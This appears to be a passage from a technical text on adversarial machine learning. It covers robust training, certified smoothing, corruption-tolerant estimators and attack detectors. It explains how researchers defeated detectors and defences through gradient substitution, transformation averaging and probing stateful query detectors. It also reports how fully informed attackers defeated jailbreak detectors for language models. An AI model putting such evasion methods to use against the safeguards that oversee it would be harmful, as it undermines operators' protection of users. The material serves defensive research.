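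In the earlier example, an attacker who knew the linear malware detector's weights could lower a file's score by 1.0. If training halved the largest weight, which applies to the third input value, he could lower the score by only 0.75. The detector would then flag a file that still scored 0.8 before he changed it, however well he knew the detector. But the detector would also respond less to the third value, and might miss malicious files that only this value reveals.

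Hardening also takes a lot of computation. With ten rounds of PGD, each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Training their best classifier took 300 million synthetic pictures and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, although it only sorts tiny CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes.

### Robust accuracy and its price

Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks. On 2 April 2026, the classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues led the CIFAR-10 list for attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which can change each colour value in a picture by at most 8 steps out of 255. It correctly labelled 93.68% of unaltered pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones, so the attacks succeeded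 on about 21% of the pictures it had labelled correctly before the attack. An ordinary network on the same list correctly labelled 94.78% of unaltered pictures and 0% of attacked ones. A well-known hardened network from 2018 had a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares hardened classifiers with unhardened ones of the same architecture to calculate how much hardening reduces ordinary accuracy. The last column below gives the paper's average reductions. The accuracy figures are for the leading entry on each list, from RobustBench in the first two rows and from Bunzel in the others.

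| Pictures and budget | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Average cost of hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 points |

The robust accuracies in the last two rows may be too high. Both classifiers include a component called MeanSparse, and other classifiers with this component lost two to three points when researchers designed attacks specifically against it.

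These lists may also understate the best results, because the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, and 95.76% accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) used a far larger training set and beat earlier ImageNet records by 11.4 points for the ℓ∞ norm.

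More computation is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. They estimated that, even with unlimited training images, reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

In a small study, people seemed to reach only about 90% accuracy on the attacked pictures. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. A classifier that scored 100% on this test would therefore be wrong about what some of the pictures now show.

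### Randomised smoothing

A good score against AutoAttack shows only that these attacks failed, and a better attack might succeed. Certified defences instead prove that no change within a certain distance alters the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do this by adding random noise to the input. Their method can turn any classifier into a certified one:

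1. Make many copies of the picture, and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Run the original classifier on each copy.
3. Return the label that comes up most often.
4. Use the counts to calculate a lower bound, *p*, on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.
5. If *p* is above one half, certify the answer against every change with a Euclidean length below *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

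Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability *p*. For pixel values from 0 to 1, if σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

This formula treats all the other labels as a single rival. If the target also has an upper bound *q* on the probability of each other label, it can use *R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)). With *q* at 0.05, the radius in the example rises to 0.73.

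The proof works by finding the worst possible classifier. Altering the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the original cloud the label with probability *p*, the one most affected by this shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, the label still has a probability of at least 75% after a change of length 0.3. The bound falls to 50% at a length of 0.64, and beyond that another label might win. The proof assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it applies to a network of any size.

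The target has to estimate *p* from a sample, which lowers the radius it can certify. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same label, the target can be 99% confident only that *p* is at least about 0.876, which gives a radius of 0.58. Even if all 1,000 get the same label, the radius is only 1.30. A larger radius requires more copies or more noise, and noise makes the picture harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius on ImageNet.

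| Radius | Noise, σ | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Proving robustness in the ℓ∞ norm has also meant a large loss of accuracy. One 2020 network on RobustBench labels just 44.73% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Its proven accuracy is 32.24% when each pixel value can change by up to 8 steps, and AutoAttack reduced its measured accuracy to 32.64%, close to the proven minimum.

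### Changes outside the certificate

A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, even if it was wrong. It also covers only changes that are small by the chosen norm. In a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of length 0.64, the certified radius, could alter a single value by 163 steps out of 255, or all the values equally by less than half a step each. The ℓ∞ budget of 4 steps in the ImageNet comparison allows changes of length up to 6.1, more than nine times the certified radius.

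Cohen and colleagues prove that their guarantee can't extend to any change outside the radius unless the defender knows more about the original classifier. Other kinds of noise can give guarantees for other norms. Earlier researchers used Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than normal noise, to get a guarantee for the ℓ1 norm. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the method to attackers who change the labels in the training data.

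None of these norms is a good measure of what an attacker can do to a physical scene. Turning a road sign by a few degrees or putting a sticker on it can change thousands of pixel values by large amounts. A certificate also doesn't protect the observation channel. If image scaling replaces a sloth with a shark before the picture reaches the classifier, the certificate applies to the shark image, so the target also needs safer scaling.

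### Estimators that tolerate false readings

Designers of state estimators can limit how often an attacker alters readings instead of how much he alters them. An ordinary Kalman filter moves its estimate in proportion to the innovation, which is the difference between a reading and the filter's prediction of it, so one sufficiently false reading can move the estimate any distance. Engineers often give less weight to readings with large innovations, but this method has no strong guarantee.

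A defence that deletes every reading above a fixed size can also fail. A quantity that takes random steps of about 1 is typically about 100 from its starting point after 10,000 steps. The limit has to be at least that high to keep genuine readings, so the attacker can add errors of the same size.

Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions*, assume that the attacker gains control of each time step at random, with a probability η below one half. He can replace the readings at those steps with any values and coordinate them over time. The estimator doesn't know which readings are false. Chen and colleagues compare it with an ideal estimator that does know and ignores them. For a linear system that meets some standard conditions, they prove that their method's excess error is at most about

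*C*η log(1/η) (*m* + *d*(σ²/τ²) log log *T*).

Here *m* is the number of quantities measured at each step, *d* is the number of quantities in the state, and *T* is the number of steps. σ² is the variance of the system's random motion, τ² is the variance of the sensor noise, and *C* depends on the system. The error is averaged over the steps and combines the misfit to the genuine readings with the size of the random motion needed to explain them.

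The bound doesn't depend on the size of the false readings, so the attacker gains nothing by making them larger. It hardly depends on the length of the record either, since going from a thousand steps to a million raises log log *T* only from 1.9 to 2.6. This bound applies to reconstructing a path afterwards, and the guarantee for estimating the state as readings arrive is slightly weaker.

The attacker in this model can know everything about the estimator, but he can't choose which readings he controls. Suppose he controls 10% of 1,000 readings of a randomly moving object. If they are picked at random, he will control about 20 of the last 200. If he can choose, he can take 100 of the last 200 and report an invented path that starts from the object's true position and moves just as naturally. Half of those 200 readings then fit the real path and half fit the invented one, and the estimator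 can't tell which half is genuine. By the end, the paths are usually about 20 typical steps apart, so any estimate will be at least about 10 steps from one of them.

Chen and colleagues show that the average squared error from this attack grows in proportion to the length of the record, so no estimator can offer a comparable guarantee against it. The assumption that readings are corrupted at random suits intermittent faults or interference better than a sensor that the attacker has taken over. The gradual attack on a Kalman filter described earlier falsified 100 readings in a row. Under the random assumption, the chance of controlling 100 particular readings in a row is about 1 in 10³¹, even with η at 0.49.

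### Independent channels

If an attacker always controls one sensor, the target needs information from another that the attacker doesn't control. With two sensors, the target may be able to detect that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. Chen and colleagues give an example in which only two readings carry information about a quantity and they conflict, so no method can determine which is false.

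With three sensors, the target can use the middle reading. If two uncompromised sensors place a vehicle at 100 and 101 metres and a compromised one places it at 150, the middle reading is 101, while the average is 117. An attacker who controls one sensor can move the middle reading only within the range between the other two, but an attacker who controls two can move it anywhere.

An attacker who wants to deceive several channels at once has to reach all of them. A false obstacle that fools both a camera and a radar, for example, has to produce a convincing picture and echo in the same place at the same time. The attacker needs a separate guess at the channel, *ĉ*, and the inference rule, *ĝ*, for each sensor, and also has to know how the target compares the sensors' readings.

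The benefit of using several channels depends on how the target combines them. Suppose there are three channels, and an attack on any one succeeds 60% of the time, independently of the others. If the target acts only when all three agree, the attacker succeeds 22% of the time. If it goes by the majority, the attacker succeeds 65% of the time, more often than against a single channel. A majority vote helps only if each attack fails more often than it succeeds. Requiring agreement protects better, but an attacker who controls one channel can then stop the target from acting.

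These calculations fail if the channels share a weakness. Two cameras with similar networks are not independent, because a pattern computed for one may transfer to the other. Hardening both networks may not help, since hardened networks are also better surrogates for each other.

The same reasoning applies to people. A woman who receives a message that appears to be from her bank can check it by calling the number printed on her card. However much an attacker knows about her, he will then fail unless he can also intercept that call.

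### What knowledge is still worth

No change within a certified radius can mislead the target, so an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing it, even if he has the original classifier's parameters. He could still benefit from knowing the random noise in advance. The target uses a limited number of noisy copies of the input, so he could look for a change that misleads the classifier on those copies.

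Knowing the classifier also helps an attacker choose which pictures to attack. In Cohen and colleagues' test, the classifier labelled 18% of pictures correctly but could not certify them at a radius of 0.5. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate the radius for each picture and pick one with little protection. For example, if σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.55, the radius is 0.06.

Adversarial training does not provide a proof of robustness, so knowing more about the defence can help an attacker even within the perturbation budget. *RobustBench* explains that its leaderboard accepts attacks designed for particular defences, partly to stop researchers from tuning new defences to AutoAttack. One classifier on the CIFAR-10 list appeared to have a robust accuracy of 71.28%, but its designers had built it from an earlier hardened network, and attacks computed on that network helped to lower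 the figure to 64.20%. AutoAttack already includes white-box attacks, so the seven-point drop came from knowing how the defence was made.

An attacker who knows which changes the designers prepared for can look for others. He may make larger changes than they planned for. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 47% at 8 steps, 22% at 16 and 11% at 32 after adversarial training. He may also switch to another norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points between norms for ten leaderboard models, apparently the accuracy they lose under the norm against which they perform worst.

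For language-model agents, designers can't easily define the set of allowed changes, because a message can keep its meaning while every word changes. Training on known injections doesn't guarantee protection against new wording, as MetaSecAlign's failures against an automated search showed.

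## Defence by detection and secrecy

A target that an attacker can still mislead may be able to recognise the attack and refuse to answer. Examples of such detectors include networks that screen pictures, the residual alarm of a power grid, and the anomaly test that protected the less sophisticated player in the ultimatum game. A defender can also hide how the target works. Both approaches do well against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector or the hidden details, so their value depends on how long it takes the attacker to find out.

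### Satisfying two systems at once

Suppose the linear malware detector described earlier gains a second check, which rejects any file whose second and fourth values add up to more than 1. In the malicious file they add up to 0.7. An attacker who doesn't know about the check raises both values by 0.25, as before. The score falls below zero, but the total is now 1.2 and the check rejects the file. An attacker who knows about the check still raises the second value by 0.25 but raises the fourth by only 0.05. The total is then exactly 1, the score is −0.1, and the file passes both tests.

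The defender can respond by lowering the limit. With a limit below 0.8, no change within the attacker's budget passes both tests. But the check then also rejects every harmless file with a total above the limit.

Against neural networks, the attacker can combine the two requirements in one optimisation problem. He looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + *c*[ℓ(*t*, *x* + δ, *w*) + *m*(*x* + δ)],

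where *m* is the amount by which the detector's score exceeds its alarm threshold, or zero if it doesn't, and *c* sets the balance between a small change and a successful one.

### Ten detectors and a stronger attack

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against attacks of this kind. Six were much less effective than their designers had concluded from tests with weak attacks, even when the attacker ignored the detectors. An attacker with full knowledge defeated all ten. Five made no difference to this attacker, three forced slightly larger changes to the images, and two helped only on simple images.

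The table gives results for three of the detectors. The last column shows the average Euclidean size of the change that a fully informed attacker needed.

| Detector and pictures | Attacks caught when the attacker ignored it | Change needed without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "attack" label, handwritten digits | 98.5% | 2.05 and 2.26 |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 and 0.227 |
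| Disagreement among randomised copies, handwritten digits | 75% | 2.05 and 3.68 |
| Disagreement among randomised copies, CIFAR-10 | 95% | About five times larger with it, at 1.1 |

Some detectors relied on differences that had little to do with attacks. One method looked for unusual statistical components in a collection of digit images. It worked because the border pixels in those images are almost always black, and typical attacks brighten them slightly. An attacker can leave those pixels alone, and the method found no difference on CIFAR-10.

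The randomised detector runs the classifier many times with some of its units switched off at random, and raises an alarm if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of attempts. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a strong defence. They then searched for changes that misled many randomised copies at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes were still too small to see even after a fivefold increase in size.

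### Defences that only hid the gradient

A defence can also appear strong because it stops the attacker's calculations from working. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a major machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access, though none came with a proof. Seven of them made the gradient useless to the attacker but did not remove the errors it would have led to. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially.

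One of these defences converts each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually doesn't change the row, so the gradient doesn't show an attacker which way to change the pixel. Athalye and colleagues used the real conversion to compute the classifier's answer, but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The designers had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to about 8 steps. The new attack reduced this to 0%. When the designers combined the conversion with adversarial training, they reported 80%, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, lower than the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone.

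An attacker with full knowledge of the target should do at least as well as one who has only a surrogate, so a surrogate attack that does better is a warning sign. Attacks computed on a surrogate had already lowered the accuracy of the 80% defence to 67%, which showed that the designers' own white-box attack was too weak. A success rate that doesn't rise with a larger budget, or doesn't reach 100% with an unlimited one, is also suspicious.

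### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Designers often turned to detection because it seemed easier than labelling attacked pictures correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the advantage is limited. Suppose a detector is robust at distance ε for some picture. It labels the original correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε. Anyone with this detector can define a classifier that is robust at half the distance:

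1. Run the detector on the input, and return its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and return that label.

If an attacker has changed a picture by at most ε/2, the original lies within the search area and the detector accepts it, so the search will find at least one accepted picture. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 from the altered one, and therefore at most ε from the original. Within that distance, the detector gives the right label to every picture it accepts, so the label must be right.

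The search in step 2 is far too slow for real images, so the construction does not produce a usable classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. This implies that a slow classifier could reach 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers much more robust than the best at the time. Most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks.

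One of these claims, from 2018, implies 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 10 steps. That still looks implausible, because the classifier that led RobustBench in April 2026 had only 73.7% against smaller changes of up to 8 steps.

A detector could in principle escape this argument if slow computation made robust classification much easier. Tramèr considers this unlikely because a lack of data seemed to be the main limit on robustness. Later results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that more computation during training also helps, but the slow classifier uses its extra computation only when it labels a picture. The proof also needs a true measure of distance, so it doesn't cover stickers, whose size researchers usually measure by area.

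Certified defences closely match the predicted factor of two. One detector has a proven accuracy of 37% at 8 steps, while a classifier has 39% at 4 steps.

### Jailbreak detectors in 2026

Detectors for language models can fail in the same way, as several of the twelve defences described earlier did. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals to identify jailbreaks, each set to raise false alarms on about 5% of ordinary prompts. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the detector, the four caught 0% to 28% of attacks on Llama2-7B and none on Vicuna-7B.

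A new detector by Zhang and colleagues caught 76% of the attacks designed against it on one model and 85% on another. Both models are small and date from 2023, and the detector's designers ran the tests themselves. The detector bases its decision on how a prompt's neighbours rank by distance. Ranks have no useful gradient, so the attack used a smooth approximation. A better approximation might lower the detection rates, as happened with the defences of 2018.

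Seven existing detectors flagged 3% to 55% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about a bomb-shaped cake. The new detector flagged 2%, but its reference set included prompts of this kind.

### When most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless inputs, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs then include 100 attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 inputs are harmless and cause 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, come from attacks.

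The same result follows from Bayes' rule. The prior odds of an attack are 1 to 9,999, and an alarm multiplies them by 99, which gives odds of 1 to 101. Lowering the false alarm rate improves an alarm's reliability far more than catching the last few attacks does.

| Attacks caught | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.0% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 50% |
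| 85% | 4% | 0.2% |

The last row uses the new jailbreak detector's rates on Vicuna-7B. Carlini and Wagner advise designers to report how many attacks a detector catches at a false alarm rate of 1%. That makes detectors easier to compare, but a busy service would need a much lower false alarm rate.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If people review every alarm, they read about 100 harmless inputs for each attack they find. If the target refuses every flagged input, it turns away one harmless user in a hundred. For an agent that reads 50 documents during a task, a 1% false alarm rate per document would interrupt about 40% of harmless tasks.

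Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their errors were independent. Two detectors with the first row's rates would still catch 98% of attacks, and half of their joint alarms would be correct. In practice, a harmless input that triggers one detector may well trigger the other. Alarms are also more reliable where attacks are more common. If one in 100 inputs from newly created accounts were an attack, half of the single detector's alarms about those accounts would be correct.

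### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. Security researchers apply this principle to defences of all kinds. The defender should assume that the attacker knows the design and rely only on a small secret that is easy to replace.

The case for the principle is strongest when researchers evaluate a defence. A designer can't know what future attackers will learn by studying the product, questioning former employees or guessing. If a test assumes that the attacker doesn't know the design, its result may become invalid once somebody publishes the details. Athalye and colleagues think that a convincing test should at least let the attacker send queries and know the architecture and training algorithm. The parameters, training data and any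 random choices can stay secret. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, because a defence that takes ten seconds to defeat is no more robust than one that takes a second.

But an attacker with a rough copy of a classifier can often do much of the damage he could do with an exact one, whereas a guess at a cipher key is normally useless if even one digit is wrong. The practical value of keeping the classifier's parameters secret therefore depends on how much less damage he can do with a rough copy and how quickly he can improve it.

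### Random choices and secret parameters

A target can process each input differently, so that the attacker doesn't know exactly what the classifier will receive. One 2018 defence resized each picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. This allowed about 12,500 combinations of size and position. The designers' strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of these combinations, left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. They thought an attack on the full range would be computationally impossible.

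Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples in each round, using expectation over transformation, the same method that helps an attacker prepare a sticker for many viewing angles. Accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. Ten samples per round were enough against another defence, which switched off units of the network at random. An attacker who has a copy of the target can simulate its random choices, so he needs about ten times as much computation but no further information about the target.

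Randomness hinders an attacker more if he has to query the target. Suppose a picture is so close to the decision boundary that the target labels it a shark 55% of the time. He would need about 270 queries to be 95% sure of getting a majority for "shark", whereas with a fixed classifier he would need one.

Secret parameters force the attacker to rely on transfer. Carlini and Wagner tested this by splitting a collection of digits between the defender and an attacker who knew the type of defence and how to train it. Against the network with the extra "attack" label, the attacks succeeded 98% of the time with an average change of 5.3, compared with 2.26 when the attacker knew the parameters. Against an ordinary network, they needed a change of 5.1 when the parameters were secret and 2.05 when they were known.

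Hiding the parameters more than doubled the change the attacker needed, while the detector added only 4%. The comparison is rough because the networks in the transfer test had half as much training data. Retraining the target with new parameters would probably not help much. The attacker made no queries to the target, so he would have nothing to relearn, and a change that transfers doesn't depend on one particular set of parameters.

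### Changing a power grid's settings

A grid operator can make an attacker's model out of date by altering the grid, an approach called moving-target defence. Some transmission lines have equipment that adjusts their effective susceptance. The operator updates the estimator with the new value, while the attacker still uses the old one.

The two border lines have susceptances of 10 and 5, and in this example their flow meters provide the only measurements of the angle between the two regions. The operator raises the first susceptance to 12. An attacker who still changes the two flow readings in a ratio of two to one now causes a residual, because the correct ratio is 2.4 to one. If each meter has a typical error of σ and the alarm is set to give 1% false alarms, the attacker's changes alone reach the threshold when they add about 33σ to the first reading and 17σ to the second, so the operator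 has limited the attack only loosely. Raising both susceptances by 20% would not limit it at all, because the ratio would stay the same.

The new setting stays secret only until the attacker has collected enough readings. In simulations by Higgins and colleagues, the attacker needed about 200 sets of measurements, or three to four hours at one set per minute. An operator who changed the settings every hour would give him only 60 sets per setting. But an attacker who knows which lines are adjustable may need fewer than 200, because he only has to update the values for those lines. He can also test his model against new readings before he attacks, so the change may delay him without exposing him. The operator has to adjust lines in the area the attacker is targeting, and each adjustment changes how power flows through the grid.

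### Limits on queries

A service can limit how many queries each customer can make. In a 2019 experiment on CIFAR-10, two attacks that used only the model's output labels needed an average of 14,720 and 325,200 queries to produce one targeted error. At 1,000 queries a day per account, they would take about 15 and 325 days. An attacker with 100 accounts could cut these times to under four hours and a little over three days.

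A limit on queries is more effective when the service returns only labels, because a score for every class gives the attacker more information per query. A stricter limit would also slow the attacker down, but it would turn away ordinary customers who send many pictures.

### Watching for suspicious sequences

The 2019 experiment comes from Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, who tried to detect the search for a deceptive input instead of the finished product. An attacker who estimates a gradient or follows a decision boundary has to send many pictures that are almost the same. Their detector works as follows:

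1. Convert each picture into a short list of numbers, using a network trained to give similar pictures similar lists.
2. Compare it with the customer's earlier pictures, and find the 50 closest.
3. If their average distance is below a threshold, cancel the account and clear its history.

They set the threshold so that 0.1% of pictures from an ordinary collection would cause an alarm. Both attacks still succeeded every time, but the shorter one triggered 288 alarms on average and the longer one 6,377. The detector needs 50 earlier pictures before it can raise an alarm, so it caught the attacks at almost every opportunity. The attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts.

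An attacker who knows about the detector can disguise queries by rotating each picture or changing its brightness, which Chen and colleagues call query blinding. These changes usually leave the label the same but make the pictures look less alike. Query blinding reduced the number of alarms, though every version of the gradient attack still caused at least 100 on average. The estimate of false alarms may be too low, because it assumes that harmless customers send unrelated pictures. A customer who uploads successive frames of a video might look like an attacker.

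Later detectors compared each query with those from all customers, so opening more accounts no longer helped. One of them, Blacklight, refused queries similar to earlier ones and cleared its records about once a day. None of the attacks its designers tried succeeded, and they calculated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found that an attacker can infer the detector's rule from its refusals. He varies how much his queries differ, sees which ones the detector refuses, and estimates how far apart they have to be. He then searches with queries that are just different enough, and replaces any that the detector refuses. With this method, the best attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against all four detectors tested, up from nearly 0% against the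 strongest. Feng and colleagues describe the number of queries as reasonable. The attacker didn't need to know in advance which detector the target used, or whether it had one.

The defender can also try to hide the alarm. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before closing an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the alarm. Feng and colleagues modified the later detectors in several ways, but their attacks still succeeded at a high rate. A stricter similarity rule would force the attacker to make his queries less similar to one another, which makes his gradient estimates worse, but it would also affect more harmless customers. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on how many attack queries a broad class of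 these detectors can catch at a given false alarm rate.

None of these detectors can recognise an attack computed entirely on a surrogate, because the first picture the attacker sends may be the finished one. Chen and colleagues therefore propose combining their detector with a classifier trained to resist transferred attacks.
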